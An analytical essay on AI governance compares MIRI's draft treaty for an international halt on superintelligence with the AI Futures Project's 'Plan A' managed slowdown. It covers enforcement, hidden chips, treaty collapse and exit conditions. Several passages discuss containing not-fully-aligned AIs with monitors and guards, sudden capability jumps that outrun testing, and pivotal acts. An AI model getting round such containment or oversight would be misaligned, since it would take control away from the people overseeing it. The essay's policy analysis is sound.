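After two years the limit would be fewer than two H100s, and after about two and a half years it would be a single chip. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary people's computers, which the drafters think would be wrong even if it were possible.

MIRI worries more about sudden breakthroughs, because they might come with little warning. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing needed by a factor of about 7, equal to nearly two years of normal progress. Somebody might also find an entirely different way to build AI that needs far fewer chips.

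The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts ways of spreading training across unmonitored sites, and research into better AI chips or ways of making them. Officials would decide which of this work could continue under monitoring and which must stop. Nobody could fund, teach or publish the prohibited work. The drafters compare this to the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about designing nuclear weapons secret as soon as somebody thought of it.

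To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors in high-risk organizations. The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. Governments could also offer researchers other work. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an international center did this for former Soviet nuclear scientists so that they wouldn't sell their skills to other countries.

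Scher and colleagues say they aren't excited about restricting research and that it is normally a bad idea. They also concede that a few researchers working on a new approach with ordinary computers would be hard to detect, which makes the research restrictions one of the draft's weakest points.

### Enforcement and changing the rules

The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could admit other members later. Under it, a Coalition Technical Body would track chips, inspect facilities and update technical rules such as the training limits. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The council would act only by consensus, and either country could veto the technical body's decisions. Amendments to the agreement would also need consensus. Other countries could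 suggest changes but couldn't vote on them.

The earlier draft on the book's website would have created an International Superintelligence Agency with a 15-seat council, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries. The council would have decided most questions by majority vote. The new arrangement is probably more acceptable to the two countries that matter most. Neither could weaken the rules without the other's agreement, but either could also block a stricter limit.

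Inspections have the same problem. Given credible evidence that a country had a secret project, the council could order an inspection, and the country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. But the council needs consensus, so China or the United States could block an inspection of its own site. Under the earlier draft, a majority could have ordered one.

The proposal relies on the two countries to watch each other. Each would run its own verification using its intelligence services, and the technical body would have to share everything it knew with both. Whistleblowers would get legal protection and asylum.

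If a country or company tried to build superintelligence anyway, other members could impose sanctions, freeze its assets, refuse visas, or appeal to the Security Council. As a last resort, a member could sabotage the project with a cyberattack or destroy its data centers by military force. It would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and why, and stop once the threat was gone. It couldn't use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. The council would review the action afterwards, and the other members would promise not to retaliate against a measured attack. The drafters cite precedents including the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

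These rules would also apply to countries that never signed or that left. A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters before leaving. Abecassis, one of the four drafters, presents the agreement as a defensive military coalition and compares it to past cases of former enemies joining forces against an urgent common threat. The drafters write the threat of force into the text because they think it will deter countries better if everyone knows about it in advance.

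### What could make it fail

Scher and colleagues believe that the agreement would have been technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments had adopted it at the time of writing. They warn that AI progress could weaken it and that the political will for it doesn't exist. They also list its drawbacks, including lost benefits from better AI, the end of the American lead, and surveillance powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They call their numbers best guesses. The nuclear and chemical weapons treaties they cite show that governments can adopt similar rules, but not that such rules would work for AI.

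The draft's assumption that catch-up algorithmic progress is a factor of 3 per year may already be too optimistic. In December 2025 MIRI published an analysis titled "Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year". Catch-up progress reduces the compute needed to match what earlier AI could do. At a factor of 3, a run at the 10²⁴ FLOP limit would after one year be roughly equivalent to the run that produced DeepSeek-V3. At 60, it would be equivalent to about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Only about 30 models had used even 10²⁵ by 2025. If the higher figure is right, governments that took a year or two to negotiate would have to set much lower limits than the draft does. In April 2026 the team examined another possible weakness, covert training spread over many sites.

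Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published a conference version of the report in July, with the same title and the same caveats in its abstract.

MIRI answers the point about political will by saying that it often appears suddenly. A near miss, a popular movement or better-informed officials could change governments' minds. MIRI doesn't expect governments to adopt the whole agreement at once. The United States and China might begin by promising not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then open secure lines between their officials and notify each other of major training runs. Later they could test inspection methods together, negotiate limits on training, and bring in other countries.

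People at MIRI differ on whether a halt to research should come first. The commentary on the book's website advises against starting with smaller steps that leave research running, on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand and may not get any clearer before it is too late. MIRI's governance team, in its research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, prefers to build the off switch first and halt later.

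### What the halt is for

The halt would give people time to learn how to build superintelligence safely. MIRI's January 2024 strategy set two conditions for ending the halt. People would have to understand the relevant questions far better than they do now and have good reason to trust that understanding. They would also have to be able to keep such systems away from malicious or careless users.

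Scher and colleagues suggest more specific conditions for ending the halt. The alignment field should be strong and have a record, over several years, of solving the problems it works on, and experts should agree that the methods for superintelligence work. A single project under worldwide monitoring might then build superintelligence with due caution. Governments could also insist on first dealing with unemployment or the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last for decades. They say that five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and that leaders could always end a long halt early if alignment research went well. *The Problem* suggests that the work could take several generations of researchers.

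Soares and Yudkowsky don't think people should try to align AI at humanity's present level of intelligence. They would rather people enhance human intelligence and leave alignment to the much smarter people who result. One route they mention is uploading (whole-brain emulation), which would mean running a detailed copy of someone's brain on a computer. Others at MIRI have varying amounts of hope in this.

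MIRI's reasons are partly practical. A regulator would struggle to judge when an alignment method was good enough to end the halt, because experts might disagree and the decisive test could kill everyone. MIRI thinks it would be much easier to tell whether an enhancement had worked, and that a failure would be far less dangerous. Enhancement might also bring many of the benefits people hope to get from AI.

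Some readers of the strategy objected that uploading is decades away, while dangerous AI may be only a few years away. One guessed that breeding more intelligent people by selecting embryos would take a century or two. These timelines are a serious problem for anyone who sees enhancement as an alternative to a halt. They matter less if the halt comes first, but then the halt has to last until the technology arrives.

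Another reader doubted that enhanced people would be safe, since even a very kind person might destroy everyone by accident after running on a computer for what felt like millions of years. Soares has a similar worry about AI, that good conduct might not survive an enormous gain in ability. An enhanced person does have the great advantage over an AI of starting with human motives, so nobody has to work out how to install them. The reader agreed that uploads would probably be safer than AI but thought they might provide only a few extra years. Others suggested enhancing many people slowly and together, so that no one became much more powerful than the rest.

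The draft agreement would let governments end the halt once other experts were satisfied that ordinary researchers had solved alignment, and it doesn't list human enhancement as a condition. Soares and Yudkowsky doubt that people with today's abilities should attempt the problem, so on their view the halt would have to continue until more capable people could work on it.

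## Is an international halt open to the same objection?

Developers who reply that nobody has an alignment method that would survive a sudden jump in capabilities can raise the same objection to MIRI's own remedy, an international halt. Nobody has a proven way to stop the whole world from building AI, and MIRI's leaders would have agreed with that in 2022.

Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* that people can't simply decide not to build AGI, because chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving algorithms and publishing them. He supposed that two years after the leading actor became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. If the most powerful actors all held back, weaker ones would still become able to build it, with cheaper hardware and better published methods. Holding back, he wrote, "just delays this time limit". Soares wrote the same year that global coordination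 couldn't be done and wouldn't relieve enough of the pressure.

Yudkowsky allowed one exception, a complete worldwide halt to progress in both hardware and software. MIRI's current proposal aims for roughly that but doesn't quite meet his condition, because a few researchers with ordinary computers could escape notice.

MIRI has mostly changed its mind about the politics. By 2024 public interest had helped persuade it that a halt was unlikely but worth pursuing. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes Soares's July 2026 statement that a full shutdown "has a shot". Public interest is some evidence that governments might listen, but weak evidence that they could keep a demanding agreement for decades. MIRI had also lost hope in alignment research by 2024, so a halt could have become its best option even if it was no more likely than before.

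Developers can therefore fairly point out that MIRI expects its own plan to fail, but it would fail in a different way from theirs. Google DeepMind could carry out its alignment plan perfectly and still lose control if capabilities jumped suddenly, because the plan assumes they won't. If governments carried out a halt perfectly, there would be no large training runs in which a jump could happen. The doubts about a halt are whether governments would agree to it and keep to it, and what they would have at the end.

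### The main rival, Plan A

The most detailed alternative to a halt is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* set out in July 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen, Ryan Greenblatt and three co-authors recommend it as "the least bad plan we currently know of", but do not predict that it will happen. They expect superintelligence in 2030 without a deal. In Plan A it arrives in 2040, because the United States and China agree to slow down and keep developing AI under joint limits that rise over time.

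The two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new chips and find the existing ones. The forecasters think they could locate 98.5% of the existing chips. The governments would then move the chips to licensed data centers where each country could audit the other's work. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the necessary monitoring technology is one to two years away. IFP, an American policy institute, has recommended that the US government's AI testing center and the industry form a consortium to prototype and deploy such technology.

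Companies would still train and sell AIs, but only in monitored data centers and below a ceiling on ability. Both countries would raise the ceiling together. They would speed up in the early 2030s, then pause mid-decade at AIs about as capable as the best human experts. Guards, monitors and other AIs would contain these systems so that, even if they weren't fully aligned, people could use them for useful work, much of it alignment research.

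In the scenario, governments would give the AIs the final say over a few critical matters, such as nuclear weapons, around 2040, once people were very certain the AIs were aligned. Human governments would keep making ordinary policy. Superintelligence would follow soon afterwards, although Scott Alexander says that if the AIs asked to wait until 2100 to be sure, people should let them.

This plan is a slowdown only compared with what the forecasters otherwise expect. According to a summary of a Kokotajlo interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy would still roughly double every year under the plan, and only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s.

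The forecasters also considered a full shutdown, which they call Plan S. They are sympathetic to it but expect that it would be unstable and that governments would be hard to persuade. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one of them wrote that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

Soares called Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen, but he doubts it would work as written. He expects that people working with AIs on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. He thinks the honest answer is likely to be that modern methods can't safely produce superintelligence, and that people probably wouldn't listen to it. But he thinks the attempt might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to shut everything down, so he doesn't regard it as completely fatal.

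Plan A also relies on a version of the continuity premise. Governments can pause at the level of the best human experts only if AI passes through that level slowly enough for them to stop it there. To make this more likely, the forecasters propose getting most of the improvement from bigger training runs and holding back new algorithms, because computing power is easier to measure and ration than ideas. But if Soares is right about the well that a system slides into after enough training, a bigger run could set off the jump just as a new algorithm could.

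The scenario includes a similar near miss. In 2031 a Chinese company finds signs that an AI could learn on the job from small amounts of data. If a model could pick up new abilities while people were using it, tests before its release would be nearly worthless, which is close to what Byrnes and Soares fear. Because all AI research is public by then, others quickly notice. Chinese regulators think the method is fine, American regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents argue by telephone until they agree to a ban. The plan therefore has a response to a jump that researchers can see coming, but it offers much less if the first sign is a finished model.

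### A halt only postpones the problem

A halt by itself doesn't pass the test that Soares set for alignment proposals in 2022, because governments could enforce one for fifty years and still not know how to align a superintelligence. Whether a halt leads to a solution depends on what researchers do with the time.

*AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a pause would also stop much of the progress in alignment, because alignment researchers need large models to study. It cites the period before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when nobody had anything like a general AI to experiment on. Alignment researchers then did theory, argued about philosophy on LessWrong, and occasionally ran toy experiments, and the essay considers the results poor.

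That history is a poor guide to a halt that began now. The draft agreement would let people keep using existing models, which are far more capable than GPT-3. Work like Chen and colleagues' could continue without a stronger model, and researchers would have plenty to study for years. But they couldn't learn how a much more capable system behaves, which is what they most need to know if a jump is coming.

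Waiting also carries risks. Alexander mentions nuclear war, engineered pandemics, and "mirror life", meaning synthetic organisms built from mirror-image molecules. More time spent on alignment should lower the danger from AI, but these other dangers accumulate, and at some point more delay does more harm than good. He doesn't worry much about them over five years, but he thinks they are a reason to end a halt after some decades, and certainly not to let it last centuries. Even people who accept most of MIRI's argument may therefore think a halt of several generations is too long.

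Ending the halt could also be dangerous. The essay argues that if governments stop AI development temporarily and then remove all the limits, a fast takeoff becomes more likely, since companies could apply several years of new chips and ideas at once. A commenter who disputed much of the essay agreed with this. But governments strong enough to stop AI development should be able to lift the limits gradually, unless the halt has collapsed against their wishes.

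In 2022 Yudkowsky treated a delay as almost worthless, which made sense if it would last only until the next company caught up. That reasoning doesn't apply to a delay of thirty years. His remark about a hundred years and unlimited retries implies that he already thought people lacked time as well as retries. A halt would provide some of that time but not the retries, at least not with superintelligence itself.

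### Nobody knows when it should end

An exit condition is what must be true before a halt or slowdown may end. MIRI has named some, but none that an official could simply measure. Advocates of a managed slowdown often conclude from this that MIRI's treaty has no exit plan.

A defender of the treaty argued to Larsen on LessWrong that Plan A had no more of an exit plan than MIRI did. The treaty would create an international body with the power to change the rules. That body could judge safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use, once researchers had produced credible ones. The defender thought that writing anything more specific today would be "pretty fake", because the people making the decision would know much more than anyone does now.

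Larsen answered that if the body started approving AI development, the world would basically be following Plan A. He also wanted development to continue only after credible safety cases, but thought a case could suffice if it showed that people could contain an AI, even if they couldn't show that it was aligned. His bigger complaint was that the treaty doesn't try to speed up safety research on current kinds of AI, and would slow it down substantially. He thought it reasonable to sum this up by saying the treaty has no good exit plan. He had no objection in principle to waiting for human enhancement, and said he would like to do that in a good world.

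The defender replied that MIRI clearly intends people to build superintelligence one day, after taking much more care. On this view, the two plans are nearly the same until governments have the race under control, and differ only in what they aim for next. The defender suspected that the real disagreement was about how events would go in practice, especially if people with MIRI's views became a significant political force.

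The defender is right that neither plan has a formula for ending. But under Plan A, researchers could gather evidence by studying and using stronger AIs, while under MIRI's treaty they would have only existing ones. Whether that favors Plan A depends on whether an AI can be strong enough to help with the hardest parts of alignment and still weak enough to contain. Skeptics of a managed slowdown tend to think it can't. Larsen thought containment might plausibly work but wasn't confident, and he would fall back on something like human enhancement if it didn't. He argued that extra years before the decisive step would help a lot, so rejecting Plan A would require believing a very strong version of "current plans are doomed."

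Plan A has few arrangements of its own for settling disputes. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique by someone with little sympathy for either plan, objects that the forecasters explain in detail how each country would watch and threaten the other, but not how the two would decide what to allow. In the 2031 episode, the two presidents handle a dispute by shouting at each other. Countries usually sign agreements to reduce the number of things they will have to fight about, as the World Trade Organization's members did with its system for settling disputes. The critic doubts that any procedure could satisfy both countries, because one of them would reject whoever held the deciding vote.

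One of Plan A's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better one. The author also thought that openness and mutual threat, with countries muddling through case by case, would be a big improvement on having no agreement.

MIRI's draft specifies more procedure and requires consensus, so the halt would continue if the two countries disagreed about a safety case. That is the safer default if a sudden jump in capabilities is possible, but one government could prolong the halt long after the evidence was good enough to end it, and the other might then withdraw.

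Plan A and an international halt both still face Yudkowsky's first critical try. Mowshowitz, who takes Plan A seriously but doesn't endorse it, says it ends with handing over to the AIs and hoping that people got it right the first time. A halt ends the same way, though perhaps with wiser people and a better theory.

### Nobody could agree to it or keep it

Mowshowitz says two of the most common objections to Plan A are that America would never accept such a deal and that China never would. Both apply at least as strongly to a halt. He answers that if they are true, people should get to work on an alternative. This is a fair response to someone who accepts the danger, but it doesn't make either government more willing to agree.

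The forecasters expect China to agree mainly because it is losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie. The critic is less sure. The United States has perhaps an eight-month lead in AI models, but China leads in electricity generation, batteries, industrial robots and much else, and a confident rising power may not think it needs one of the most invasive agreements in history. Plan A's author answered that whichever country is behind has more reason to want a deal, so if China caught up, the United States would become more interested.

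Leaders also have personal reasons to prefer speed. A commenter on Raemon's *Shut It Down vs Controlled Takeoff* observed that most people with power in government are over 50 and will probably die of natural causes unless superintelligence transforms medicine first. Plan A offers them cures within about a decade, while a halt of several decades offers them very little.

The treaty's defender disputed that a halt is harder to negotiate than a managed slowdown like Plan A. The defender argued that nobody expects governments to adopt either one all at once. Governments would start with whatever cooperation they could get and build on it, and after completing Plan A they would need another two or three steps to reach a halt. Larsen thought a halt was probably a bit harder, but said even that wasn't obvious, since a halt might appeal more to people who dislike technology in general. Plan A would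 automate large parts of the economy, which may not be popular.

#### Hidden chips

The forecasters assume that each country cheats as much as it can, and that China hides the 1.5% of chips that nobody finds. They calculate that a secret project would need somewhat more than a decade to turn those chips into a decisive military advantage.

One reader was baffled that a secret project would need ten years to do one year's work, since in the forecasters' own account the deal stops AI about a year short of superintelligence and all later research is public. An author answered that progress depends heavily on computing power, and that the secret project would have the equivalent of only about 500,000 H100s. The world would have about 200 million at the start of 2029, half of them doing AI research, so the project would have about 1/200 as much computing power for research as everyone else together.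 The author also expected lie detectors and better monitoring to expose such a project before 2040.

Half a million chips is a plausible figure, since it falls within the range that MIRI's own team gives for smuggling into China. A cheat would also gain more under a halt than under a managed slowdown. In Plan A, the legal projects keep advancing, so a small secret one stays behind them, whereas during a halt the secret project would be the only one advancing. One of Plan A's authors imagined a halt in 2040 in which talks about restarting AI were making no progress, while a secret project with 100,000 chips had made its algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient and was a few years from automating AI research. The author didn't think it was obvious which plan was better, and neither plan's figures have been tested in practice.

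#### Better algorithms

Controls on chips stop working if somebody finds a way to build dangerous AI with few of them. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought that researchers probably would, and that Plan A would make the problem worse by requiring them to publish. *Total research transparency would be nice* explains that Plan A's regulation depends mainly on letting each country see all of the other's AI research. The commenter instead wanted to let only people with security clearances work on advanced AI, and to make spreading what they learned a serious crime.

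An author replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and safety cases, but was open to them if governments had the will and could limit the damage. Another participant asked what would happen once the American and Chinese governments both had a highly efficient algorithm that each could run in secret. The commenter answered that keeping the algorithm from everybody else would be better than publishing it, but still put the probability of human extinction within three years at 95%. The commenter saw the restrictions as a way to gain time.

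MIRI's draft is closer to the commenter's view. Its research bans protect a halt better against new algorithms, but they severely restrict scientific freedom. Whether that protection is necessary depends on how often such discoveries happen. Someone replying under the LessWrong copy of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* thought that sudden improvements that work on far less computing power than the leading projects use have been rare, and saw no reason for them to become more common under Plan A. This argument applies the continuity premise to research. A low past rate won't much reassure people who believe in a sharp left turn, because they expect an event of a kind that has rarely or never happened before.

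#### Broken treaties

Alexander thinks the biggest risk of going too slowly is that the agreement falls apart. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades, but tensions over Ukraine led to the suspension of the last one in 2023, and it expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Larsen said AI agreements often broke down in his team's war games.

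A halt needs to last longer than Plan A's deal, so it has more chances to fail. If an agreement has a probability *d* of collapsing in any year, the probability that it survives *n* years is:

survival = (1 − *d*)ⁿ

With *d* at 3%, an agreement has about a 74% chance of lasting ten years and a 22% chance of lasting fifty. The 3% is only an illustration, and a real agreement might grow stronger as inspectors gained experience. But the calculation shows why the forecasters want to finish within a decade or two, and why a halt of several generations would need an unusually durable treaty.

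The consequences of a collapse matter as much as its probability, and here Plan A has a problem that may be worse than MIRI's. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares it to building large structures out of dry wood next to a fire. Plan A holds back software while the world goes on building data centers. By 2033 there would be about 100 times as much computing power as in 2030, and by 2040 about 10,000 times as much. The forecasters estimate that each tenfold increase would make an uncontrolled burst of AI progress about five times faster. If *C* is the growth in computing power:

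speed-up = 5^(log₁₀ *C*)

That makes a burst 25 times faster in 2033 and about 600 times faster in 2040, so one that would have taken a year without the deal could take two weeks, or as little as a day. Plan A would have created the conditions for the sudden jump it was meant to prevent.

The forecasters know about this problem, and they propose that each country be able to destroy the other's computing power. The United States would put its data centers in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular permission from the other to keep running. If one country broke the deal, the other would destroy its data centers.

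Forethought doubts that this would work. Detecting a violation might take days, and by then the burst could be over. The bigger worry is whether a government would go through with enforcement. Fear of retaliation, which keeps countries from attacking under nuclear deterrence, would here keep a country from enforcing the deal, since destroying its rival's data centers would mean losing its own. By the late 2030s, it would also have to destroy the factories and robots that could rebuild its rival's data centers, and these would make up most of the physical economy.

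Forethought leans towards doing things the other way round at first, by banning new chips and letting software improve slowly. Governments could start building data centers later if they needed to, but would find it very hard to dismantle existing ones. A sympathetic review, *Plan A by AI 2040*, questions whether speed is a major cause of the danger. The reviewer expects the risk to depend on how much people have learned about aligning AIs by then. Forethought says that if extinction is already 99% likely on the present course, a faster burst can't make things much worse.

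MIRI's halt has a milder version of the same problem. Since chip production would continue, a halt that collapsed after twenty years would leave more AI chips than there are today, although it would also have held back the research needed to use them well. Some readers of Plan A wanted to dismantle the chip supply chain by destroying the most advanced factories and the machines that equip them. That would leave little to restart with and would be easier to check than a ban on research, but it would hurt everyone who uses computers, so it would be even harder to agree on.

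### What a sudden jump would do to each plan

Part of the objection also applies to a halt. MIRI can't show that governments would agree to one or keep to it, and its evidence for this is currently no better than the developers' evidence for the continuity premise. But governments would probably find out that they couldn't reach an agreement while there was still time to try something else, whereas developers might not find out that their alignment methods had failed until after a jump in capabilities.

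| | What it relies on | What happens if a jump comes |
|---|---|---|
| Present course | AI abilities growing gradually enough for developers to find and fix faults between models | The methods fail in a system that may already be too capable to stop, and rival companies are close behind |
| Managed slowdown (Plan A) | Two governments finding nearly all the chips, and being able to pause AI at about the level of the best human experts | Both governments may see the danger early and ban the method. If the jump carries a model past the pause, containment may fail, and if the deal has collapsed, the stock of chips makes everything faster |
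| International halt (MIRI) | Governments stopping large training runs and dangerous research everywhere, perhaps for decades | A legal project is unlikely to cause one. If a secret project or a cheap new algorithm does, people are no better off than their alignment research during the halt has made them |

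## Does a critique with no alternative plan give developers reason to change course?

Version (b) of the reply, that nothing else does better, is right about the choice between alignment methods. If every method a developer could adopt would fail after a sudden jump in capability, the chance of a jump is no reason to switch methods. But a developer also decides whether and how soon to build a more capable system, and the chance of a jump can matter a great deal to that decision.

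People who argue about version (b) tend to treat three questions as one: what is true, how confident to be, and what to do. Suppose a hiker plans to cross a gorge by a footbridge, and a walker at the hut tells her that the storm may have washed it away. Whether the bridge is still there depends on the storm and the bridge. How confident she should be of reaching the next village by dark depends on how reliable the walker is and what she had already heard. What she should do depends on her options. Even if the walker knows no other way across, the hiker can stay another night, or set out early enough to get back if the bridge is gone.

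Anyone who makes the reply already grants that the developers' plans would fail *if* a jump came. That criticism alone shouldn't much lower the confidence of a developer who already believed it. Shah and colleagues had written into Google DeepMind's plan that they depend on continuity, so they learn nothing new when MIRI repeats the point. An argument that a jump is more likely than they thought should lower their confidence, and Soares offered one when he compared training with evolution. His argument may be weak, but its strength doesn't depend on whether MIRI has a method of its own.

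Losing confidence in a plan can give developers reason to act differently even when they have no better plan. Suppose an airline learned that its planes were twice as likely to crash as it had believed, and that no manufacturer sold a safer one. It would have no reason to switch planes, but it should still tell the passengers, inspect the planes more often, and reconsider whether to fly them.

### Must a critic offer something better?

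In the philosophy lecture *Must Criticism Be Constructive?*, Geuss (2012) imagines that his aunt has died in a routine operation because the surgeon was incompetent. He can say what is wrong: she is dead and shouldn't be. He may not be able to say what would have had to be different in her body for her to survive, and he can't tell the surgeon how to operate. Being able to say the first would make his criticism constructive in a weak sense, and the second in a stronger one, but he thinks a critic can be right without either.

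Whether a complaint is useful depends on who hears it. Geuss's complaint about an incompetent surgeon won't improve the surgeon's technique, but he could also take it to the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors and can stop the surgeon from operating. MIRI's criticism similarly gives an alignment team little to work with, but a chief executive can act on it when deciding whether to start the next training run, and so can a government deciding whether to allow the run.

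Geuss thinks people who demand constructive criticism often use the demand to shift the burden of proof. They decide what anyone can reasonably expect of them, and critics then have to fit their complaints to that. A developer who assumes the company will keep building frontier AI will count only better ways of building it as constructive.

A better alignment method would answer only part of the criticism. One reader of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* summarized its case as three claims. The first is that no alignment plan works even on paper. The second is that even with a good plan, people would get it wrong on the first critical try, as engineers do with the first rocket engine of a new kind. The third is that companies in a race won't be careful, so they will skip tests they could have run. Only the first claim calls for a new alignment method, and a developer could respond to the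 third now by running the tests.

Geuss doesn't dismiss the demand altogether. It can usefully remind critics that somebody has to decide what to do, and he thinks neither accepting nor refusing it is always right. The surgeon example also favors the critic, because a routine operation could have waited for a better surgeon. If the aunt had been dying and no better surgeon had been available, an incompetent one might have been her best chance, and "he shouldn't have operated" would need some defense. Developers who expect somebody else to build the dangerous system anyway think they are in roughly that position.

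### Keeping a theory until a better one comes along

The demand for a replacement has a respectable history in science. Lakatos writes in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* that the historian of science Thomas Kuhn thought it naive to insist that scientists reject a theory as soon as something "refutes" it. In Lakatos's account, Kuhn would allow them to criticize the dominant theory and propose new ones only in rare moments of crisis.

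The philosopher Imre Lakatos agreed that scientists may reasonably hold on to a theory that has made false predictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* describes one of his key examples, the orbit of Mercury. Mercury's closest point to the sun shifts over time in a way that Newton's mechanics can't explain unless another large body is pulling on the planet, and there seems to be no such body. Astronomers knew about the problem for decades but kept Newton's theory until Einstein's came along. Lakatos thought they were right to keep it, even though it turned out to be wrong.

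Copernicus's followers went much longer without an observation their theory predicted. If the earth goes round the sun, the nearest stars should appear to shift slightly against the more distant ones over the year, but nobody managed to detect this until 1838, nearly three centuries after Copernicus published.

Lakatos explained such cases by dividing a research program into a hard core, which scientists protect, and a belt of surrounding assumptions, which they adjust when a prediction fails. A developer could describe its own work this way, with building, testing and repairing successive generations of models as the hard core and the continuity premise as one of the surrounding assumptions. On this view, if critics find fault with that premise, the developer should adjust it and carry on until somebody produces a better program. The developer could add that it is better placed than Newton's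 followers, because Mercury's orbit was an observation that contradicted their theory, and nobody has yet observed a sharp left turn.

This is sound as advice about what to study. Researchers shouldn't abandon the developers' methods over a failure that hasn't happened. But MIRI's research deserves the same tolerance. Agent foundations has gone more than ten years without producing a usable method, which is a short time compared with how long Copernicus's theory needed.

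Deciding what to build differs from choosing a scientific theory. Astronomers needed some theory to make predictions, and a slightly wrong one was far more useful than none, but a developer who has no safe method can decline to train the next model. Newton's error about Mercury was also harmless because it didn't affect the planet's orbit, while a developer's error about continuity could kill people the first time it matters.

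Suppose astronomers in 1900 had planned to send a crew past Mercury on a route where the small error in Newton's theory would be fatal. Even without Einstein's theory to replace it, they would have had good reason to keep teaching Newton's theory and equally good reason not to send the crew.

### Who owes a plan?

In the December 2022 thread, Bensinger said that organizations building AGI need a plan in a way that MIRI didn't. This matches how people usually treat someone who creates a danger. A company that wants to store explosives near a school has to show how it will prevent an accident. Parents who object don't have to design a safer warehouse, and if they can't, that isn't a reason to let the company go ahead.

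Bensinger did recommend that developers aim for a "pivotal act", which means using the first powerful AI to end the immediate danger from all the others. Of the acts that would be enough, he advised choosing the one that is easiest to align an AI to carry out, probably the one that needs the least dangerous thinking. For example, developers might prefer a system that normally looks for solutions within one field and needs permission before it draws on every field at once. This advice describes a kind of plan but leaves open how to align the system.

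Another participant saw a huge difference between believing that humanity needs a pivotal act and recommending one to the people pushing the frontier, which they thought was bad advice. Such an act would take a great deal of good judgment, and this participant thought those people had shown poor judgment by doing that work at all. The exchange shows that critics pressed for an alternative may propose one that their listeners would carry out badly, when the advice they have most confidence in is "don't build this yet".

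The best objection to Bensinger's claim is that refusing to build isn't neutral if others will build anyway. A commenter in the same thread suggested that OpenAI's alignment team may have had to choose between using language models for alignment research and being left behind once AI automated the rest of machine learning. The commenter added that if circumstances leave only one option, nobody should expect it to be particularly good. On this view, developers didn't create the danger and are only choosing how to respond to it. MIRI is also asking other people to accept risks, such as the collapse of a halt, so it owes a plan as much as developers do.

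This is a better excuse for the alignment team than for the company. The reader who had spent two hours on OpenAI's plan assumed that only the alignment team endorsed it, and that the team couldn't affect what the rest of the company built. A team in that position has to work with whatever its colleagues produce. But the company's leaders decide what it builds, and if they argue that "someone else would do it," they ought to support that prediction about their rivals with evidence.

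The reader also made a deliberately jarring comparison to dropping a nuclear bomb and studying the people it hits to learn how to treat radiation exposure. That may be the best way to learn, and if others are going to drop bombs regardless, somebody should study the results. It would still be better not to drop one yourself, and to try to get everyone else with a bomb to agree not to. The reader thought doing nothing would be better than going ahead in the harder case, where AI assistants work poorly, improving them also speeds up dangerous research, and the results are bound to leak.

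The objection applies more strongly to MIRI's influence over people who aren't developers. Also in 2022, a forum critic complained that MIRI seemed almost certain that alignment research would fail, yet hardly discussed other approaches. MIRI could have said that it would keep working on alignment but that everybody else should try something different. An organization that affects how other people spend their careers owes them some explanation of why the alternatives are worse.

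MIRI's answers at the time were thin. In a discussion MIRI published in November 2021, someone asked Yudkowsky how he would reassign researchers if he could, and he said the first reply that came to mind was "I don't know." Bensinger later listed things worth doing, including finding ways to understand what goes on inside models, trying new approaches to alignment, and building teams that could take advantage of an unexpected breakthrough. These suggestions are sensible, but none addresses what a company should do about its next model. Since MIRI began proposing a halt, it has owed a fuller answer, and the draft agreement at least gives people something specific to criticize.

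Criticism without an alternative plan does change what some people do. One reader of Yudkowsky's April 2022 post wrote that it had finally convinced them to try to solve alignment, because they could no longer expect the experts to do it. A leading alignment researcher reportedly lost motivation after repeatedly hearing that every plan would fail. These are two anecdotes from sympathetic circles. They show that such criticism can motivate people or discourage them, which is a reason to be careful about tone but doesn't affect whether the critic is right.

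### A worked example

Every number in this example is invented. It compares a developer's options by the probability that each ends in catastrophe, meaning a disaster on the scale that MIRI fears. A sudden jump in capability has a 30% chance of happening. If the developer builds on its present plan, catastrophe follows 90% of the time with a jump and 10% of the time without one:

risk = 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 10% = 34%

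| What happens | Calculation | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| The developer builds on its present plan | 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 10% | 34% |
| The developer switches to MIRI's technical research and builds on the same schedule | 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 10% | 34% |
| Governments agree a halt that is certain to hold | assumed | 15% |
| Governments agree a halt with a 50% chance of holding, and the present course resumes if it fails | 0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 34% | 24.5% |
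| One developer stops and equally risky rivals continue | rivals run the same risk | 34% |

The example assumes that MIRI's methods would fail as often as the present plan, which is roughly what MIRI's leaders believed about everything available in 2022. Switching to MIRI's research would therefore gain nothing, so the reply holds here. A developer who took the criticism to mean "use our agenda instead" could fairly ignore it.

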